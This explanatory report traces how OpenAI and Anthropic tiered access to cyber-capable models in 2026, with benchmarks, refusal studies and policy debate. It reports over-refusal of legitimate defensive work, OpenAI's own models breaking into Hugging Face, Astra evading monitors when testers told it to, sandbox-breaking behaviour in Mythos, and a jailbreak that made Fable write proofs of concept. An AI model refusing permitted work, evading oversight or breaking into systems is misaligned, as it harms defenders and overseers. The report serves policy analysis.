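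Customers at that level might also have to give up some privacy. Some business customers have Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their requests or the model's answers. OpenAI warned that it might limit this arrangement for customers using permissive models, particularly those who reached the model through another company's platform, where OpenAI would see less of who was using it and why. OpenAI needs that information because it relies on monitoring customers once it has switched off most refusals for them. A security firm that has promised its clients confidentiality might have to choose between that promise and the more permissive model.

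Willison found the announcement "difficult to follow," and OpenAI did mention "additional tiers" without listing them. OpenAI gave a clearer account three weeks later.

### One request, three answers

By 7 May OpenAI had three levels of access. Most people used GPT-5.5, released two weeks earlier, with default restrictions. Verified defenders used the same model with fewer blocks. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview.

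The access levels loosen different layers of the default restrictions. OpenAI trains the model to refuse some requests, and classifiers can stop an exchange regardless of how the model would have answered. Verified access to GPT-5.5 mainly relaxed the classifiers. GPT-5.5-Cyber was a separately trained model with weaker refusals.

OpenAI's React Server Components example shows how both layers work. When an ordinary user asked for a working demonstration of the flaw, which had been public since December 2025, either layer could stop the request. If the system flagged the chat, a notice pointed the user to Trusted Access for Cyber, so honest users who had never heard of the program learned they could apply. If GPT-5.5 itself declined, it offered safer help, including rules for spotting attacks in a server's logs and a document explaining the fix.

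For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to run it against, then offered to add a repaired version of the server. A defender would run the exploit on both servers to check that it works on the old one and that the patch stops it.

When the verified user then asked for an attack on a live server, GPT-5.5 declined and offered to help check servers the user owned, while GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted. GPT-5.5-Cyber had tested its code only on the local demonstration server, and the address in the example was a placeholder.

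The user in the example never claimed to have the server owner's permission, and the answer that OpenAI published from GPT-5.5-Cyber did not request proof of it. The response depended on the account's access level, which makes such accounts attractive to thieves. OpenAI checked permission outside the conversation, through stronger verification, limits on approved uses and monitoring. From 1 June it required individuals who used its most permissive models to adopt login protection that resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems had such protection.

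Verified defenders still could not get help with stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. They could now get help from GPT-5.5 with binary reverse engineering, which OpenAI had presented three weeks earlier as a special feature of GPT-5.4-Cyber. This is only one case, but OpenAI did move an ability from its highest tiers to ordinary verified users, as it had said it would.

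OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests. It did not intend the model to be much better at security work than GPT-5.5, or expect it to score higher on every test. Every customer already had a model that was about as skilled, so OpenAI's tightest restriction in May was on access to a model that refused less. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June.

### Blue and Red

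In August OpenAI built its tiers around the two layers, the classifiers that screened cyber requests and the model's own training. Daybreak Blue gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model of the time, without the classifiers. The model's training was unchanged, so it still refused some requests, such as testing the defences of a live system. Daybreak Red gave approved users GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to accept many of those requests.

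This explains why Blue raised the completion rate only from 1.5% to 2% in the company's internal test of advanced exploit requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all of them on its own, so removing the classifiers changed little. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model on offer in May, completed only 57.3% on the same test, although it was meant for such requests. OpenAI said that security researchers had complained about that model's persistent refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

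One uncomfortable example that OpenAI published with these figures is a request for a tool that would get past a Mac's password protection and read a browser's cookies, the small files that can keep someone logged in to a website. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. Thieves use tools like this to take over accounts, and in May OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities it would block even for verified defenders. Professional testers also imitate thieves, with a client's agreement, to find out whether the client would notice. The request doesn't show whether the user is a thief or a tester, so OpenAI depends on having approved the right people.

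GPT-5.6-Cyber was still not clearly stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model ordinary customers had. It did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on ExploitGym, but worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributed the worse result to shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit writing, Sol did better under the standard step limit. OpenAI rated both models High.

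In the same post, OpenAI tightened the conditions on verified users by requiring every individual in Daybreak, including Blue, to use a hardware security key from 1 September. It also listed legal attestations and restrictions on approved uses among its controls. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio called the two tiers "a good first step" in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

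### The Astra delay

Before Astra, OpenAI had released its general models to everyone and kept separate, more permissive ones for approved users. With Astra, the concern was the general model itself.

On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Acting before it had confirmed the level was the safer choice because the tests were unfinished.

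Because the Critical rules cover development as well as release, OpenAI had to change how its own staff worked with Astra. It moved testing into isolated environments, cut the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. Monitors read the model's written reasoning as it worked and could trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. OpenAI also said it would ask government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test what the model could do.

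Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of the Astra training and testing jobs that OpenAI had paused under the new controls were still on hold. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

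Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had by then determined that Astra was Critical. That was premature, since OpenAI's post of the same day said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

It is hard to say how much of the pause came from the Critical rule. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," referring to the July break-in by its own models. Two weeks later, it wrote that after the break-in it had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to harden its training infrastructure. The break-in and the warning about Astra came within weeks of each other, and OpenAI responded to both with the same work on isolation and monitoring. The pause shows that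 OpenAI will delay a model, but it is weaker evidence that the framework alone would have made it do so.

OpenAI set new safety and security requirements, then restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experiments when it declared Astra Critical on 1 September.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on one of the automated tests, ExploitBench, in which a model is given a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and must write a full working exploit.

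Astra's perfect score on known flaws may overstate its ability, because people had already discussed these flaws in public and some of that discussion could have been in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that had become public more recently, and labelled the set June to August 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra got its own code to run on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while generating far less text.

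Twenty flaws in one piece of software is a small sample, and OpenAI wrote and marked the test itself. But during the test Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them as part of an attack. It cannot have memorised them from public discussion, so finding them is the best evidence in the automated tests that Astra's skill was real. OpenAI said it was reporting both flaws to the software's maintainers.

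For the expert-led assessments, specialists worked with Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong defences. In the browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that began when the browser opened a web page file. The attack broke out of the sandbox, the walled-off area where a browser runs untrusted code, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. Attacks like these matter more than the test scores because real attackers need to do the same things.

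The published Astra results reflect access through Daybreak Blue, without the classifiers applied to ordinary users. This is reasonable for a capability rating, which should measure what a model can do with few restrictions, but the scores do not show what an ordinary user could do with the released product. Because Blue leaves the model's own refusals in place, the scores might also understate what Astra could do without them.

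One of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical is that a model can exploit flaws in "many" hardened systems without a person stepping in. The results in OpenAI's announcement concern one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough to meet the "many" condition and how much the specialists' involvement mattered. If it was wrong to rate Astra Critical, it delayed the release by a few weeks and irritated a lot of customers unnecessarily. If it had wrongly rated Astra High, it would have released the model under weaker rules than it needed. I expect most people who accept the framework would also have chosen Critical.

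### What OpenAI released on 3 September

Two days after the rating, and 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed." Ordinary users therefore got a model with Critical cyber capability, along with stricter safeguards meant to keep them from using that capability. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of alpha testers. It planned to include Daybreak Blue users later but gave no date.

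Earlier in the year, someone who bypassed the default restrictions would have reached a model rated High, and OpenAI's most permissive models were separate products. Someone who bypasses Astra's restrictions reaches the Critical capability. The release therefore depends mostly on the default restrictions. Verification determines which defenders get more help, but it doesn't stop anyone from bypassing those restrictions.

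OpenAI also added a default restriction on the model's own conduct. Whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, monitors check its reasoning and actions for anything unauthorised and can stop the task. OpenAI first built this system for its own staff's use of the model. The monitoring applies even when the customer has done nothing wrong, and verified defenders need it as much as anyone else. OpenAI admitted that Astra could sometimes evade monitors of this kind when testers told it to try.

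OpenAI had warned before the release that its extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. Someone using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, might be able to review the action that triggered a pause and then continue. For customers using Astra through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model, the task would stop. A security team that scans its code automatically overnight could find the scan unfinished the next morning.

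OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, found Astra less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers and monitors that surround it in the product, so the product can still interrupt people more often. Only the product's behaviour matters to a defender waiting on a scan, and OpenAI did not estimate how much legitimate work it expected to block.

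### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its first specialised cyber model with a Critical rating. The Indian Express reported that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High.

This time the restricted model was also the more skilled one. The Vanguard USA, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* (NewsBricks, 2026) gives its success rate on ExploitGym as 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The model also rarely refuses, completing 96% of requests to build exploits and 97% of those for authorised red-teaming, meaning simulated attacks that the target's owner has agreed to. These are OpenAI's own measurements. If they are accurate, a defender left out of Red in November lacked access to a more skilled model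 as well as one that refused less, so the decision about whom to admit mattered more than it had in May.

OpenAI also changed how it limits its models. In May, GPT-5.5 refused a verified user's request to attack a live server because that kind of task was off limits at that level. GPT-6 Cyber accepts nearly every kind of task, so it needs some other limit. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay "within the scope that researchers set," which limits the systems it may act on. This suits professional testers, whose contracts name the systems they may attack, but it also makes the user's description of the job more important.

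OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to Red customers in stages and added safeguards, including further identity and account security requirements, more monitoring, and more frequent checks with OpenAI when a request involved high-risk behaviour. Red customers still waiting for GPT-6 Cyber could use GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI opened to the whole tier that day.

Red customers can request their model through an alias, a fixed name that OpenAI can point at different models. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* lists GPT-5.6-Cyber as the model behind that name. The alias lets OpenAI move the whole tier to a newer model without asking customers to change their software, and presumably move it back just as easily.

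By 17 November, NATO's core institutions, France's national cyber agency, and agencies in Germany and Poland had access to OpenAI's cyber models through Daybreak, according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). OpenAI did not say which tier each was in.

Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska confirmed the fixes prevented the attacks the team had observed. Verified access seems to have helped, but if attacks were already under way, the defenders had no head start on at least some of the flaws.

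## The case for a small, chosen circle of defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and gave it to organisations it had picked instead of selling it to the public. A week later, OpenAI objected to this kind of central decision about who gets to defend themselves. Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that the same skills serve attack and defence, and that other developers would soon have them, but concluded that the makers of the most widely used software should get the model first.

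### What Mythos Preview could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its security skill to its strength in programming and reasoning. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

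Anthropic described three examples of the flaws the model found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

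The maintainers had fixed all three by the time Anthropic published them. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but once a fix is out, Anthropic can release the document and anyone can check that it matches the hash. Until then, outsiders had to take the total of "thousands" on trust.

Anthropic also tested whether the model could exploit flaws. The *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes giving Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in that version into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably and could use four different flaws. The test was easier than a real attack because Anthropic ran Firefox's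 code engine without the browser's sandbox. Nearly every success also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed.

In outside testing, an early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Nobody was defending that network, and it had little monitoring. The model failed on a simulation of the systems that run industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The testers thought it might have done better with a larger computing budget. Still, the evidence that Mythos Preview could find flaws in code was much stronger than the evidence that it could defeat a well-run organisation's defences.

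### Fixing software at its source

Anthropic's launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

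Anthropic created the program because it thought time was short. It expected models with these skills to spread before long, possibly to people who would not deploy them safely. It thought securing the world's systems might take years, while AI would probably advance a great deal within months.

The FFmpeg flaw illustrates why a few software makers might be the right place to start. One correction by FFmpeg's maintainers can reach every program that uses it. If a thousand town halls had Mythos Preview, many might find the same flaw, but none could repair it for the others, and the maintainers would have to read all their reports. Adding searchers helps only if finding flaws is what limits progress. On 22 May, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that progress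 now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them.

A small circle also let Anthropic remove most of the limits on the model. Its classifiers sorted risky activity into three categories: prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk dual-use work such as developing exploits, and ordinary dual-use work such as finding vulnerabilities. For partners, the classifiers monitored these activities without blocking them. Anthropic said that if a strong model were generally available, it would block the prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, exploit development too.

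Each additional user increases the risk of misuse. Suppose one approved user in a thousand is an impostor or has their account stolen. A program with 1,000 users would have about one bad account, and a program with 10,000 would have about ten. With a model that finds zero-days in every major browser, one bad account might be enough to do serious harm, so a small circle reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

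The outside tests also lend some support to OpenAI's objection that a few software makers can't secure everyone else's systems. The testers built their simulated networks with weaknesses that are common in real ones, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and no vendor can fix those for its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about different kinds of weakness, and organizations such as hospitals usually have both.

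In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended Anthropic's decision. He contrasted it with OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, when nobody knew what harm the model might do. He saw a specific danger in Mythos, because anyone with a credit card would have had zero-day exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth." His claim goes further than the outside tests did, but exploits for every major operating system and browser would still be a serious danger.

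Anthropic relied on its own judgement in withholding Mythos Preview from general sale. It noted in the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The policy would have allowed a general sale. OpenAI's framework at least names the level of cyber capability at which safeguards must tighten.

### The June expansion

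On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. The company estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

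This approach openly ranks defenders by how many people depend on them. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had not promised objective criteria, so it broke no promise by ranking them. The ranking was still painful for those left out, and Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic never defended the small circle as permanent. In the June post, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools, which about 200 then had. Anthropic said it could not put the model on sale because that would require safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. It had not developed such safeguards and, as far as it knew,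 neither had anyone else.

### One model with two sets of limits

A week later Anthropic made a model of the same class generally available. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the release of one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, with safeguards that passed requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers through Glasswing.

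Anthropic had not solved the problem it described on 2 June. It set Fable's safeguards cautiously, giving up precision for strength, and admitted that they would catch some harmless requests, though on average they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average is reassuring for most customers but is a poor guide to how often security teams trigger the safeguards, because their ordinary work consists of the requests the safeguards look for. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that Fable 5 might pass on some legitimate security work.

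The pairing narrowed what Anthropic reserved for the small circle. In April it had kept the whole model from the public, including any benefits for medicine or ordinary programming. From June it withheld only certain kinds of help. Many more people benefited from the model, but Anthropic now had to rely on the default restrictions to prevent misuse, which in April it had done by limiting access to a short list of partners.

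The defenders' access also turned out to depend on the US government. Over the summer, the government issued an export-control directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Any defenders abroad who relied on Mythos 5 had no say in either step.

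On 21 August Anthropic added another way for people outside the circle to benefit from Mythos 5. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harmful work. It argues that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could therefore have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, a tool that returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they could not ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside products that hospitals and utilities already use.

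This is Anthropic's best answer so far to the charge that it serves only large firms, because a hospital gets some of the benefit without a place on the access list or staff who can run the model. But a list of unfixed flaws is useful to a thief as well as to the software's owner. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code, and the announcement did not explain how the tool would distinguish an owner from someone with a copy.

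Anthropic repeated the pairing with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Liu, a user who had also joined OpenAI's program, described the two models in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* as identical except for more permissive safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic kept the arrangement for a third generation, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and claimed that the safeguards were just as robust. If both claims are right, Anthropic is recovering some of the precision it gave up in June.

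### Three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams looser limits on its Opus and Sonnet models but no access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) repeats that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and it now offers verified defenders three levels of reduced blocking. The table is based on the help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), in a version that already covers Mythos 5.2.

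| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Up to 25 | None |

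All three tiers include Mythos, but they differ in how much of its help a user can get. Anthropic measured the difference by testing Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges that each require a model to plan and carry out a multi-step cyber operation. It ran each challenge five times, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). For ordinary customers, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the model completed 4 attempts and the safeguards stopped the other 46 at some point. With Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked nothing and the model completed 34.

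Anthropic's checks become much stricter at Red Team Access. A company's own testing team must show evidence of a security program, such as a recognised certificate, and of its members' skills. Someone with authority over the systems being tested must approve each test in advance. Individuals cannot apply, however good their record. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together, although existing Glasswing members moved there without a new review for the models they already used.

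In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), also listed reasons for turning organisations away: the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capability, and the risk that a government could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These worries are sensible, but assessing them requires judgement about countries and clients, which an identity check cannot provide.

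By then Mythos was no longer Anthropic's strongest model for security work. On the same page, Anthropic described Opus 5.5, which anyone could buy, as "our most capable cyber model yet." Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 scored higher in November, at 76.3%, but it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is also on general sale. The case for a small circle had started as an argument for keeping the strongest model away from the public. Seven months later the public could use the strongest model, with safeguards that blocked most of its cyber work.

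### What was left of the dispute by November

In April OpenAI objected to picking winners and to favouring companies that could pay, while Anthropic argued that caution would slow the arms race among hackers. In June Anthropic forecast that caution would gain 6 to 12 months, though the gain would be shorter if later claims that open-weight models had already caught up are right. The case for a small circle therefore depends on how much the chosen defenders got done in that time. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found 5,500 more by October. Of all these, reviewers had so far rated more than 33,000 critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic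 expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

Those numbers show that the partners used the model heavily. But they measure flaws found, and Anthropic had said in May that fixing flaws was the hard part. They also can't show whether a wider program would have found more or fewer.

Firefox gives a clearer picture of what a head start achieves. Mozilla worked with Anthropic all year, using each new Claude model to look for flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said in November that every round had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 had still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber also found serious flaws in Firefox that autumn. If that pattern holds for other software, early access to one model is not enough, and the makers of critical software will want each new model before attackers get one as capable.

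OpenAI and Anthropic now both work that way for their strongest tools. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers first, which is hard to reconcile with its April objection to hand-picking. Anthropic had moved in the other direction by selling the underlying model to everyone and opening its verification program to individuals. It also cut the price per million input tokens (short pieces of text) from $25 for Mythos Preview, which participants paid once their credits ran out, to $8 for Mythos 5.2. The lower price somewhat weakens OpenAI's complaint about companies that can't afford to pay.

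The remaining difference is how many people get the middle level of access, which has looser limits than public access but tighter ones than the top tier. OpenAI began verifying individuals in February and was planning for thousands by April. In June, the number of organisations using Anthropic's Mythos was still in the hundreds, and individuals could not get access to it through verification until the autumn. Defense Access now has no default cap, so it could catch up. But a security firm still needs separate approval for each service it sells to clients, and it cannot yet sell a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves.

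The choice between the two matters less than claimed in the April argument, because neither company's middle level allows much offensive work. Opus 5.5 completed 4 of 50 operations under Defense Access. On a different test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% of advanced exploit requests through Daybreak Blue. A company can therefore admit thousands of people at that level without giving many of them a working attack.

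## The case for giving strong cyber models to all customers

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how many defenders to admit, but both restrict access. Joshua Saxe, a longtime security researcher, would remove the restriction. In his essay *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (1 July 2026), he proposed that developers make frontier cyber capability widely available in their closed models, which stay on the developer's servers, and deal with misuse by monitoring customers, detecting abuse and responding quickly.

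He wrote this soon after the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a decision he had already attacked in a longer essay in June.

### Saxe's argument

Saxe argues that because attackers and defenders can use the same model, the outcome depends on which side adopts it faster and uses it better. He thinks defenders have the advantage because there are far more of them, they have far more of the chips that run AI models, and they control the software under attack. The maker of a web server, for example, can use a model to find and fix flaws before any customer installs the software, so attackers never get to exploit them.

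Defenders also have more to gain than attackers, because attackers are already winning. In the June essay *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe recalled that the people his employers hired to test their defences got what they were after "to an alarming degree." If a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation by ordinary means, AI adds little to that team's abilities.

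If a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, models that find zero-days should have caused a jump in breaches. Many breaches go unnoticed, but Saxe argued that investigators would still have seen many more than they did. He made a similar point about AI-written phishing, which had been available for years without transforming crime.

He also estimated that open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones. An attacker can remove an open-weight model's safety training and train it further for attacks. He thought attackers were unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them and block them. If he is right, restricting access to closed models mostly affects defenders.

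Saxe also compared the debate to earlier ones over dual-use tools. Governments tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and people raised the same fears about Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits, and about fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program large amounts of odd input to see what breaks it. Each time, he wrote, the argument that dual-use tools help defenders won because it was correct. The comparison is weaker than it looks because those tools helped people who already knew what they were doing, while an AI agent supplies some of the knowledge itself. Saxe said he would support locking down a model if the evidence ever justified it.

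He also wanted American companies to release stronger open-weight models, because he worried that Chinese models would otherwise end up running commands on servers throughout the democracies. He accepted that attackers would gain from such releases but judged the supply-chain risk to be much greater, though he gave no estimate of either. His argument about closed models doesn't depend on his argument about open-weight ones.

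Saxe most wants defenders to do routine work: closing exposed administration pages, requiring a second login step, replacing software with known flaws, and trimming permissions. An ordinary model is enough for much of this work, and for most of Brockman's advice to companies, provided it doesn't refuse.

### The incident at Hugging Face

Critics of restrictions most often cite Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. Its security team had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, so no stolen passwords or attacker data left the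 company. It finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

Cory Ondrejka made this case in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (August 2026). He is the chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes AI planning software for military commands, and he disclosed that the company has a commercial interest in the rules he discussed. He described an "access asymmetry" in which attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software, while American defenders have to go through authorisation, procurement, compliance and audit. He argued that if those rules keep the best American tools from the people defending American networks, defenders will respond more slowly and the lessons will go into somebody else's technology.

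Ondrejka conceded that "the controls exist because the danger is real," and added that verified access doesn't remove the danger, because intruders steal credentials. He wanted the government to get strong models to defenders faster, in keeping with a presidential memorandum of 5 June that promised them to national security staff "without delay." His position is closer to OpenAI's than to Saxe's.

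Hugging Face also drew a narrower lesson than its admirers have. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. The case does show a timing problem with verified access. Even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier is slow for a company with an intruder in its network, so companies would have to be verified before an emergency.

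### Others who object to the restrictions

Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the policy institute CEPA, argued that restrictions at best delay determined attackers and at worst leave defenders behind. The R Street Institute, another policy group, similarly argued that access tiers prevent defenders "not lucky enough to be selected" from scanning their code, without stopping attackers from getting capable models.

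The largest protest came in June, against the government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable to write proofs of concept. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said that the prompts were designed for defensive work and that the jailbreak could not be fixed without making the model less useful to defenders. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that the signatories also argued that other leading models had the same issue.

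The 150 signatories did not necessarily all agree with Saxe. They were defending a model that Anthropic had released with strict default restrictions, which their letter described as so aggressive that they were "the source of humor in the cyber community on launch day" (Defense One, 2026). They asked the government for proper rule-making and for time to fix problems before it enforced anything, which is compatible with restricting access to strong cyber models.

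### How often models refuse honest work

Complaints about refusals are easy to find, and two studies from 2026 put numbers on them.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) tested three models on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, although all of the work was legitimate. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most useful tasks, at 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak settings) and 34.3% for malware analysis. Hardening covers much of what Saxe wants defenders to do.

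Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of prompts without them. Students who said they had permission were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for those who didn't. Part of that gap could arise because people mention permission when they ask for something sensitive. But when the researchers rewrote the refused prompts without the claim of permission, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to make refusals more likely. The study's weaknesses are that its models date from 2024 and that it counts vague answers as refusals.

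In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested ten much newer models in November. They made three requests about each of 430 flawed programs: find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept, and write a full exploit. Three security experts rated how far each proof of concept would take an attacker towards a working attack. The researchers counted explanations and the less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky.

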